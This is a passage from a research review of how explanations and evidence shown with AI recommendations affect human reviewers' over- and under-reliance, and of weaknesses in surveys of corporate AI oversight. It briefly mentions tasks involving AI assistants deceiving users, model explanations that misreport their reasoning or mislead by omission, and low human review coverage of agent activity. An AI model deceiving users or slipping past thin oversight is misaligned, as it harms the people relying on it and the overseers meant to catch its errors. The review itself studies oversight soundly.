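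DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin conditions. In some situations, adding explanations to an AI recommendation did more harm than good, apparently because people found the explanations too persuasive.

### A retailer whose staff overruled too much

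People can also make the opposite mistake. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied a large fashion company in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school. The company's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store.

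For half of the decisions, the allocators got a recommendation from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions, holidays and other information. The simple algorithm was easy for anyone to understand, unlike the model. Both made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

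The allocators accepted the opaque model's advice more often. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, they tried to work out why and to correct it. In interviews, they described stories they had made up about how its inputs led to its outputs, and they often overruled it because of these stories. Even where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. The researchers conclude that people can overestimate how well they understand an algorithm.

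This is under-reliance. The allocators probably caught some mistakes in the simple algorithm, since they overruled it more often. They must also have rejected more good recommendations, or sales would not have suffered.

However, the allocators could not only follow the simple rule better than the opaque model, but also knew that their peers had helped to develop and test the opaque one. The researchers attribute the opaque model's higher acceptance to this involvement combined with the allocators' inability to interrogate it. Allocators might have resisted a simple rule less if colleagues had helped to build it. An interpretable rule also differs from a narrative explanation, because the allocators saw the rule itself and were not given a reason for each recommendation.

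That may be why the results at Tapestry and Solve went in opposite directions. GPT-4 gave the Solve screeners a finished argument about matters of judgement, with little in it that they could prove wrong. The Tapestry allocators saw a rule that used only three weeks of sales, and they could easily think of something it left out, such as a holiday. People in both cases seem to have acted on a plausible story, which came from the AI at Solve and from the allocators themselves at Tapestry. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two arrangements directly.

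*LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations* (2026), the registration of a field experiment at a large shrimp farm in China, describes an arrangement between these two. Workers receive AI recommendations about when to harvest, and some can also ask a chatbot about the rationale. These workers can question the reasons, as the allocators tried to do, but a language model gives the answers, as at Solve. The researchers plan to use daily data from each pond. The experiment was due to end in November 2026, and they have not yet published results.

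### What the pooled experiments show

A single experiment can mislead, so researchers also combine many in meta-analyses. The most recent, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between two answers, and researchers measured the share they got right.

Haag expresses each effect as a difference in average scores divided by the spread of the scores, so that different tasks can be compared. People who got an AI prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants). This comparison does not show whether explanations help, because the prediction alone could account for the whole gain.

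The effect of explanations is best measured by comparing people who got the prediction and an explanation with people who got only the prediction. Haag pooled results from about 7,700 participants for this comparison and found that explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If reviewers' accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points from person to person, explanations would add about 0.9 of a point.

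Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. In low-risk studies, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant. It was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled gain falls to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

Haag compared feature attribution with counterfactual and example-based explanations and found that the type made no significant difference. Counterfactual explanations describe a small change that would have reversed the output, such as "with €4,000 less debt, the system would have recommended approval". Example-based explanations show similar past cases. The result does not prove that the types are equally useful, since a counterfactual might suit one task and an attribution another. Haag suggests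 that how well an explanation fits the task may matter more than its type.

None of these figures measures how many AI errors people caught. In the example at the start of this section, accuracy rose by three points while the officer corrected fewer errors, and Haag's pooled gain could hide the same pattern or its opposite. To find out, someone would have to separate the cases in the original data where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

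The results also provide little evidence about narrative explanations from language models, because Haag included only the three older types. Haag would have excluded the Solve experiment anyway because each screener worked under two conditions, a design Haag left out to avoid learning effects. Marusich and colleagues tested narratives, and their result on accuracy agrees with the low-risk studies.

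Haag knows of only one earlier meta-analysis of this question, Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 analysis of nine articles. Haag describes its overall result as positive, while Marusich and colleagues cite it as showing that explanations often add nothing to AI predictions alone. Both descriptions can be correct if they refer to different comparisons, as Haag's 0.52 and 0.09 do. The larger number includes the benefit of the AI's predictions, so a vendor who quoted it alone would overstate the benefit of explanations.

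A better-known meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in 2024, compared people and AI working together with the better of the two working alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Although this result concerns human review as a whole rather than explanations, it does mean that in many experiments a reviewer made the AI's decisions worse, as the officer without explanations did when she turned 90 right decisions into 89.

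### Experiments that found a benefit

Although the average effect is close to zero, explanations clearly helped in several studies. Haag cites experiments by Lai and colleagues and by van der Waa and colleagues in which performance was better with explanations, and others by Bauer and colleagues and by Carton and colleagues in which the effects were negligible or negative. Marusich and colleagues, who doubt that explanations usually help, cite a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, in which Leichtmann and colleagues found that explainable AI improved people's decisions.

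Explanations may be more helpful than usual in mushroom picking because the picker can compare an explanation about the cap's shape or the gills' colour with the mushroom in front of her. In some other tasks, checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which people could check the AI by reading the passage themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. The two methods were equally hard, so the researcher Vasconcelos was not surprised that people just accepted the AI's answer.

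The most direct evidence that an explanation can help people catch errors comes from fact-checking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model when it was wrong if it gave evidence both for and against each claim. According to Okoone, the Solve researchers also suggest testing explanations that give reasons both to accept and to reject a proposal. But evidence on both sides could also make people doubt the AI's right answers, so a fall in over-reliance alone does not show that decisions improved.

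*Contrastive Explanations* also measures whether people get better at deciding for themselves, which most other experiments leave out. In the paper's approach, the AI predicts the answer a person would probably give and explains how its own answer differs. For example, the system might tell a loan officer, "You would probably approve this loan because the income is high, but the income has fallen in each of the last three years." An ordinary explanation gives the reasons for the AI's answer whether or not the person already knows them. The researchers found that explanations aimed at a person's likely misconception can improve that person's decision-making skills.

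This could be worth more to a firm than a small gain in accuracy, because an officer who has learned to notice falling incomes can spot them in files where the AI misses them. However, the approach depends on the AI correctly predicting the officer's answer, and the researchers acknowledge that explanations are less useful when it predicts badly.

Some other methods reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, but people like them less. The same researchers note that several alternatives to showing the recommendation and explanation straight away significantly reduced over-reliance, but that participants rated the experience significantly lower or took more time. A firm that chose the display its reviewers preferred could therefore end up with one that helps them catch fewer errors.

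## When does an explanation improve a review?

The mushroom pickers could check an explanation against the mushroom in front of them, while the Solve screeners had little except their own opinion to check GPT-4's argument against. Several recent teams have tested conditions that might explain such differences, and some report reviewers' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

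### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict. The researchers recruited raters online, without requiring any skill in fact-checking, and divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without AI help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the fact-checker's work.

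The main results cover the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. It was right about 60.5% of these, compared with 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, so raters had good reason to question it.

When the AI fact-checker was right, raters without help judged 71.3% of the sentences correctly. Raters who saw its search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, judged 79.3% correctly, a statistically significant gain. When the fact-checker was wrong, the scores were 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the evidence. That difference is not significant, so the evidence did no detectable harm in those cases.

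Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the fact-checker was right, at 84% to 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters who had no help, as did raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. A verdict alone also seemed to lower accuracy in these cases, but by too little to rule out chance. Only the evidence display significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, to 73.3%.

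For oversight, this result is more modest than it first appears. In the terms of the bank example, the evidence lowered w, the share of right outputs that reviewers overturn, but hardly changed c, the share of errors they correct. The study also compared these reviewers with raters who had no AI help, whereas the loan officer already sees a recommendation. To copy the result, a bank would have to show her the credit-register entries without the recommendation to refuse, or at least before it.

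The published figures for raters without help are also slightly inconsistent. Weighted by how often the fact-checker was right, 71.3% and 61.5% average to about 67%, but the paper gives these raters' overall accuracy as 69.3%. So the true benefit of the evidence may be a few points smaller than the split figures suggest.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the 280 hard sentences, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. This is a serious limit for a firm whose officers review the same kind of file for years. The results suggest that the evidence mostly helped raters with things they can do themselves after practice.

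INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports a related pattern among people playing a game with AI support. Signals that told players what to do improved the immediate decision most, but substituted for the players' judgement. Signals that only prompted players to pay attention improved that decision less, but the players also made better moves afterwards.

### Why evidence is easier to check than a reason

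A reason such as "existing debts are high relative to an irregular income" gives the loan officer a conclusion that sounds right. She can check the credit-register entry behind it, because it lists a lender, a balance and a date that she can compare with the electrician's bank statements. The entry doesn't depend on the AI's interpretation, so it can be useful even when the recommendation is wrong. Jain and colleagues think this may be why their raters did no worse with evidence when the fact-checker's verdict was mistaken.

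A language model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its answer. Showing evidence also avoids this problem, because an officer can judge whether a genuine quotation supports the recommendation without knowing how the model works.

An AI system can quote accurately and still mislead by leaving something out. Jain and colleagues warned raters that the quotations came from the web pages but might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. For example, a system could correctly quote an electrician's register entry that is out of date.

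### Showing two possible answers

Another way to avoid pushing a reviewer towards one conclusion is to offer two possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini give its two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation for each. The questions covered exam problems, long documents, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Ordinary people recruited online answered them with or without the suggestions.

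On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, people answered 28.4% correctly without help and 38.3% with the two suggestions. The model alone answered 37.7% correctly. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on those it got wrong. The model got about 46 of the 122 questions right, so roughly two-thirds of the overall gain came from just over a third of the questions.

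Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but people with suggestions did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than people without them, unlike the raters who saw the full fact-checking display. A more accurate description is that the suggestions did little to help people spot the model's mistakes. The experiment also had so few questions that it could have missed a real benefit.

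When participants saw two suggestions, they fixed on the first and discounted the second, even when the first was wrong and the second was correct. On tedious questions, some relied on a suggestion instead of checking it. Suggestions were most useful when they made checking easier, for example by pointing to one specific possibility in a long text.

The researchers also tried splitting questions into smaller ones and giving people the parts the model was unsure about. This did not produce the same imbalance between right and wrong answers, and it helped with questions that divide naturally. It failed at detecting deception, apparently because the model divided a conversation by topic, such as gardening advice, and included no question about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which left reviewers unable to catch the problem.

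Rishub Jain led both studies, so they are not fully independent. They also tested only lay people, who had no files or professional knowledge to check the AI's answers against.

### Whether the reviewer can check

In Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the reviewers did have files. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued because the other side never responded. In debt collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the claim is sound. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller one, and 32% needed to be amended before judgment.

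Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each case against legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to sue over. A language model first extracts quotations and tables from the case file. A program then searches the original documents for each one and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model writes its recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open the original page and see them highlighted.

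The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

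Accuracy improved most clearly on requirements that involve searching many pages for a fact. For the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, it rose from 86% to 95%. For the chain of companies that had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, it rose from 88% to 93%, a difference that could be due to chance. This supports the idea that citations help most when checking an answer is much quicker than finding it.

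The experiment gives weaker evidence about catching defective cases, because it included few of them. Students without the assistant rejected 8 of the 11 evaluations that involved a defect serious enough to block judgment, and students with it rejected 9. More of the overall improvement came from fewer false alarms.

The study also had no group that saw the recommendations without the quotations. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so some of the gain may have come from following it. However, students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Those differences weren't statistically significant, but they would be surprising if the students had just been copying its answers.

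### Whether the reviewer knows the subject

Expertise should help a reviewer notice a bad explanation, but it can also make her reject a good recommendation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that background to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first read guidelines that defined good praise as specific and focused on the student's effort rather than ability. GPT-4 supplied the AI's answers, and the researchers selected the tasks so that 80% of the answers were correct.

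Participants did 20 tasks under each of five conditions: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with written reasoning, the answer with the relevant words highlighted, and the answer with both. Written reasoning increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy.

When the AI was wrong, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time if they saw only its answer and 75% of the time if they also saw its reasoning. When the AI was right, their share of wrong decisions fell from 21% to 16% with reasoning. Each set of 20 tasks contained 4 AI errors and 16 right answers, so tutors who saw the reasoning made about 0.4 more mistakes per set on the AI's errors and 0.8 fewer on its right answers. Their accuracy therefore rose by about two points even though they caught fewer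 of the AI's errors. The rise was too small to be significant, but it follows the pattern of the earlier invented loan cases.

Those rates overstate how much people followed the AI, because many of the cases it got wrong were hard. Tutors working without AI also got 52% of them wrong. Showing tutors the AI's answer alone raised their error rate on these cases by about 14 percentage points, and adding the written reasoning raised it by about 9 more.

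On average across the conditions, tutors over-relied less than the other participants (66% against 74%) and under-relied more (20% against 13%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the tutors' scepticism or confidence in their own expertise. But without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the others (70% against 71%). The experiment may therefore have measured the confidence that comes with professional training more than greater knowledge. The scepticism that made the tutors miss correct answers might help a loan officer whose judgement really is better than the AI's on some files.

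### Whether the reviewer wants to know

Reviewers sometimes have a reason not to read an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part. Each saw pairs of unemployed applicants. In each pair, the AI put one applicant's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could approve both loans or follow the AI and approve one.

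In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, some participants earned a fixed bonus, while others earned a bonus only if the loan was repaid, as a bank might pay its own officers. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. People paid on repayment were more likely than others to choose the scores and less likely to choose the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

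Participants seem to have avoided what the explanation might reveal, since the gap nearly vanished when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details. Those who did learn that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports a 7.4-point shift towards lending equally. Some of the explanations used SHAP scores, according to the study's registration (Chan, 2025, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*).

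The experiment measured whether people wanted an explanation and how it changed their lending, but not whether they caught prediction errors. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, the loan officer corrected about 30% of the AI's errors when she read 80% of the explanations. If she read only 45%, as Chan's participants did, she would correct only about 17%. Her employer could cause part of that drop by tying her bonus to repayment.

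Chan ran another experiment with people who had no such motive. The AI had rated a past borrower as high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now had good reason to doubt the rating if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. When Chan walked participants through this reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%.

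Similarly, a loan officer with bank statements showing that the electrician's old loan is paid off gains the most from learning that this loan drove the refusal. Chan's participants seem to have treated their own information as a replacement for the explanation, when they needed both to judge the AI. The hiring experiment described earlier found a related problem, in which people who saw the AI's reasoning relied less on what only they knew.

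### Time and workload

In Chen and colleagues' study, tutors spent about 6 seconds on a task when they saw only the AI's answer and about 10 seconds when they also saw its reasoning. The law students worked faster with citations, because without them they had to search a case file of about 55 pages. An explanation therefore saves time when it replaces a search, but adds time when the reviewer could have judged the case quickly without it.

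Most evidence on hurried reviewers comes from research on automation bias. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half the images, they had ten seconds. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a certain DNA test.

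With the AI, the staff made estimates that were closer to the truth on average, but following its advice led them to make more errors on the 25% threshold. They changed 38 correct threshold judgements to wrong ones after seeing bad advice, and only 29 wrong ones to correct ones.

Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560 judgements made with the AI, and the researchers call this percentage the rate of automation bias. It understates how easily a wrong AI misleads a person who would have been right, because the 560 include every case where the AI was right or the person was already wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the same experiment, cites earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical decision 26% more likely.

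There were 19 of these reversals with the ten-second limit and 19 without it, but the limit seemed to make them worse. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. With so few reversals, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers reported it only descriptively. The staff also moved closer to the AI's estimates in general when hurried. The researchers note that pathologists in practice have too many samples to get through, which may affect them differently from a countdown.

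Moving towards the AI's estimate can improve a person's judgement, because the average of two independent and about equally good estimates is usually better than either. Rosbach and colleagues found that the staff gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. The danger is that a hurried person gives the AI's estimate the same weight when it is badly wrong. More experienced staff relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their judgements without it. In earlier research, people under time pressure relied more on automation in some studies and less in others.

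Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that, under time pressure, they put finishing the task before understanding how the AI had produced its output. They also adjusted their checking to the stakes and to their confidence in the AI. Some checked less on purpose, while others did not notice at the time that they were checking less. This makes it hard for a firm to learn from its staff how carefully they review.

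The court experiment differed from the job in the same way. Students had ten minutes per case, and court attorneys have about four. Worledge and colleagues think a shorter limit might increase the assistant's advantage, because people without it would have no time to search the files. But attorneys with four minutes might also accept the recommendations without opening the quotations. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court that could show which happens.

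### The conditions side by side

For Jain, Xu and Worledge, the table compares people who had AI help with people who had none. For Chen, it compares an explanation with the AI's answer alone, except in the row on tutors. "No clear change" means that any difference could be due to chance.

| Condition | Study | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown without reasoning or verdict | Jain and colleagues | No clear change | Fell, until raters had practice |
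| Evidence, reasoning and verdict together | Jain and colleagues | Rose | Fell |
| Arguments for both verdicts | Jain and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Two likeliest answers, with explanations | Xu and colleagues | No clear change | Fell |
| Recommendation with quotations from the file | Worledge and colleagues | Some, but people caught most AI mistakes | Fell |
| Written reasoning | Chen and colleagues | Rose | Fell |
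| Highlighted words | Chen and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Trained tutors compared with other people | Chen and colleagues | Lower | Higher |
| Pay that depends on repayment | Chan | Not measured, but people avoided explanations | Not measured |
| Ten-second limit | Rosbach and colleagues | As frequent, possibly more severe | Not reported |

The organisers of the MIT Sloan Management Review panel recommended that systems produce evidence for or against their results. Jain and colleagues' result supports showing evidence, at least to inexperienced reviewers, but gives less support to arguing both sides. Raters who saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate did no better than raters without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only evidence. That display contained twice as much text as any other, and the model had not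 been trained to argue both sides, so a better version might work. An earlier fact-checking experiment found that two-sided evidence reduced reliance on wrong answers.

The advice to show confidence scores looks weaker. Raters who saw a verdict with a score over-relied on it, although the scores were fairly accurate and the display labelled low scores as low. Exact scores may also give more detail than people can use. In a randomised experiment, Hoong found that loan specialists made better decisions with a simplified risk signal than with the full range of scores.

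The AI's confidence is more useful for deciding which cases a person should see. This use resembles the organisers' advice to flag some decisions for escalation. When Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on confident cases and sent the rest to people, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people also had the evidence. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from the same approach on a wider range of tasks. On detecting deception, their model's confidence did not predict whether it was right. A bank would need to check its own system before using confidence this way.

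Training is the least tested of the organisers' recommendations. Worledge and colleagues trained both groups, so their experiment can't show what effect the training had. Chan's short tutorial made people value an explanation more, which is encouraging but doesn't necessarily mean they would catch more errors. The organisers recommend teaching reviewers how a particular AI system tends to fail, but none of these researchers randomly assigned reviewers to such training. Nor did any of them test whether evidence still helps experienced staff who have a queue of files and a bonus that depends on the outcome.

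## Where is the survey evidence weak, and what study would do better?

Almost no studies have tested reviewers in the firms where they work, so evidence on how firms oversee AI comes mostly from surveys. Better questions would fix some of the faults these surveys share, but others come from asking people to judge their own conduct.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Most of the surveys of firms went to executives or to staff responsible for AI governance. At a bank, that would mean asking the head of risk instead of the loan officer.

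People also overrate their own understanding. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on 5,154 US adults. Daily users of AI were especially confident, and 82% of them said they understand the basics of how AI works. But when they judged the accuracy of 12 statements about AI, they got 49% right on average, about the score expected from guessing if each question had two possible answers. The 34% of UK financial firms that claimed "complete understanding" of their AI were not given such a test.

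The word "oversight" can also cover very different controls. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that rates companies, reviewed what 1,002 large US companies disclose about AI. Board oversight was the most common item, disclosed by 26%. Nearly half of those companies (119) made none of the other eight kinds of disclosure in the review. That 26% isn't comparable with the 27% of McKinsey respondents who said people review all generative AI output, because directors who discuss AI twice a year have very little to do with whether an officer notices an old loan on the electrician's file.

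Many survey questions also suit an older kind of AI, such as a credit model that gives one recommendation per applicant for an officer to accept or reject. An AI agent may take many steps before anybody looks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At the companies that build the most advanced models, less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). On McKinsey's question, such a company would fall into the same category, "a fifth or less", as a firm that reads every sixth output.

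### Why two ratings can rise together

When one person rates both explainability and oversight in the same questionnaire, the two ratings can correlate even if the controls themselves are unrelated. Researchers call this common-method bias because the shared method of measurement produces part of the correlation.

One person's ratings of explainability and oversight can be correlated for several reasons. Some people agree with most statements regardless of content, and some want their firm to look good or their answers to look consistent. An executive who believes that oversight depends on explainability may also assume that a firm with good explanations must have good oversight, and rate both highly. Those ratings would then seem to support the belief the survey was meant to test, even though they came from that belief.

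Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, used a formula that shows how large the effect can be:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(t₁t₂) + method correlation × √(m₁m₂)

Here t is the share of the variation in a rating that reflects the attitude itself, and m is the share that reflects how researchers measured it. The rest is random error. For typical attitude questions, the review's values are 0.298 for t, 0.407 for m and 0.556 for the correlation between the methods. If two attitudes are unrelated, the first term is zero and the second is 0.556 × 0.407, so the survey still shows a correlation of about 0.23. This is slightly more than the average correlation of 0.20 that Atf and Lewis found between explainability and trust.

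The bias can also make a real link look weaker. If the two attitudes matched perfectly, the same formula would give a correlation of only 0.52, because much of each rating is error. With these figures, a survey overstates true correlations below about 0.32 and understates those above it.

In their 2024 review *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues compared correlations from 59 meta-analyses. When both ratings were of something positive, the correlation was on average 65% larger if one person gave both ratings than if two people each gave one. At that rate, a correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.33. Collecting the two ratings at different times helped less, since correlations from a single occasion were 21% larger than those from two. Some scholars think the problem is exaggerated, and part of the gap between one-person and two-person correlations may arise because a second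 person knows less about the subject. Even so, a survey could easily ask a bank's developers about explanations and its loan officers about review.

Researchers often try to rule out common-method bias with statistics instead. *Perceived Generative AI Complementarity in Relation to Job Engagement and Job Embeddedness* surveyed people once, asking them to rate five things about themselves and their work. A single common factor fit the answers poorly, while five separate factors fit them well. The researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out common-method bias, because the bias can add to every correlation without being the only thing behind the answers.

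### Counting controls, and choosing whom to ask

Surveys usually record whether a firm has a control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep human control but weaken it in practice. BCG describes an example from lending, a December 2023 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union found that credit decisions ostensibly made by people were effectively automated, because staff routinely relied on the scores alone. Those lenders could truthfully have answered in a survey that a person made every decision.

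Another weakness is how the samples were chosen. Firms chose whether to answer the UK and Cambridge surveys, and firms that are proud of their AI controls may be more willing to reply. A larger sample does not correct this. The Rutgers survey covered over 5,000 people but used a nonprobability sample, meaning that people were not drawn at random with known chances of selection. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability-based panel of 1,330 adults. Weighting the answers to match the population made that sample about as precise as a simple random sample of 790, but its margin of error can be interpreted in the usual way because chance decided who was in the panel. Nobody has a comparable panel of people who review AI outputs.

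### What the sponsors sell

The staffing firm Connext Global (2026) reported that "Only 17% of U.S. adults say workplace AI is reliable without human oversight". It surveyed 1,000 adults through the online platform Pollfish and excluded anyone who did not use AI in their daily work, so the 17% figure applies to people who use AI at work, not to US adults in general.

HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* also presents a question about reliability as one about trust. When describing "reliable" AI, 17% of respondents chose AI that can "run on its own with minimal human involvement", 35% chose AI with light review and 35% chose AI with dedicated oversight, which leaves 13% unaccounted for. These answers show which arrangement people associate with the word "reliable", but they don't measure how often AI makes mistakes. A worker might trust AI to correct her spelling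 unaided and still choose "light review".

Connext Global has a commercial interest in the survey's results. Its web page *The AI Outsourcing Partner Built for Scale* advertises offshore teams for "human-in-the-loop workflows", and its marketing paper *The 2026 state of customer service operations* (2026) uses the survey to promote such teams. In the survey, 63% said AI output is right without fixes only sometimes or less often. The marketing paper describes them as saying that output is "only correct sometimes", but output can need fixes without being incorrect, as when an email needs a warmer tone.

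The other widely repeated figure is that explainability gaps had delayed or blocked AI projects for 85% of chief information officers (CIOs). It comes from a Harris Poll survey of 600 CIOs at large companies, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. Dataiku (2026), which commissioned the survey, sells a platform for building and governing AI.

Dataiku's press release reports that "traceability or explainability gaps have already delayed or stopped AI projects". Each "or" makes it easier to say yes. A CIO whose project started two weeks late because of missing logs would count, even if everyone understood the model. Dataiku's blog post *Decision 2 of 7* (2026) drops traceability from the figure and calls explainability "the gating factor" for AI projects. Solutions Magazine's *By 2026, AI will no longer be merely an innovation* repeats much of the post's argument almost sentence by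 sentence. CIO Dive discloses that Harris ran the poll for a technology vendor, but changes "traceability or explainability" to "traceability and explainability".

An earlier Harris poll for the same sponsor found that 52% of 812 senior data executives had delayed or blocked AI agents because of explainability concerns (Dataiku, 2025). The higher figure of 85% four months later doesn't necessarily mean that explainability problems had spread, because the later question added traceability, covered all AI projects instead of only agents, and went to people in a different job.

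A sponsor decides which questions a survey asks and which result goes in the headline. The answers may still be true, since Harris and Pollfish had no obvious reason to invent responses and many firms may need oversight staff. The best protection is to publish the whole questionnaire, including notes on who saw each question, as Pew Research Center (2026) does for its survey of 5,119 US adults on AI.

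The consultancies behind several of the larger surveys, including McKinsey, BCG and Accenture, also sell advice on managing AI. They gain if executives conclude that their companies' controls are immature, which is roughly what these surveys find. But some of what the consultancies publish does not help them sell. McKinsey reported that the share of organisations with an AI incident was steady. A client who follows BCG's advice to track rejection rates could find that a process BCG helped design isn't working.

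The problem is greater when the surveys are taken together. Unrelated errors in ten surveys would tend to cancel out, but if every sponsor sells controls, the errors will probably be in the same direction, and agreement among the ten is weaker evidence than it seems. The surveys also seldom include a question about whether a control was a waste of money.

### What only surveys can show

Surveys are still the only way to learn how common a practice is, what firms worry about and what they say they do. A laboratory experiment could not have shown that half of the financial firms answering the Cambridge survey use an explainability method, or that firms worry more than regulators about losing human oversight.

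Experiments have their own problem with realism. In the hiring experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, the 752 online participants knew only one feature of each candidate that the AI did not. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most experimental work on oversight as controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Some researchers do recruit from the relevant profession. For *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), 410 human resources managers in Germany compared a plain AI dashboard with versions that added three styles of explanation. But a manager who can interpret a dashboard may still approve a bad recommendation when busy.

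Experimenters can also use surveys to decide what is worth testing. If most firms show SHAP scores only to developers, an experiment that gives them to loan officers tests an arrangement that few firms use.

### A study inside a firm

A better study would take place at a firm like the electrician's bank, with its own loan officers and AI system. The researchers would randomly assign some officers to see explanations and others to see only the recommendations. Randomizing by officer is better than randomizing by file, because an officer who learns from the explanations on some files may apply what she has learned to files that have none.

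To count missed errors, the researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong. This is hard in ordinary lending because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The researchers could instead plant errors in files that staff have already verified. For example, they could put a paid-off loan back into an applicant's credit record, leave the bank statements unchanged, and let the AI system produce a recommendation and explanation from the altered record. Explanations written by the researchers might be clearer or more suspicious than real ones. The researchers would have to remove the planted files before any decision reached an applicant.

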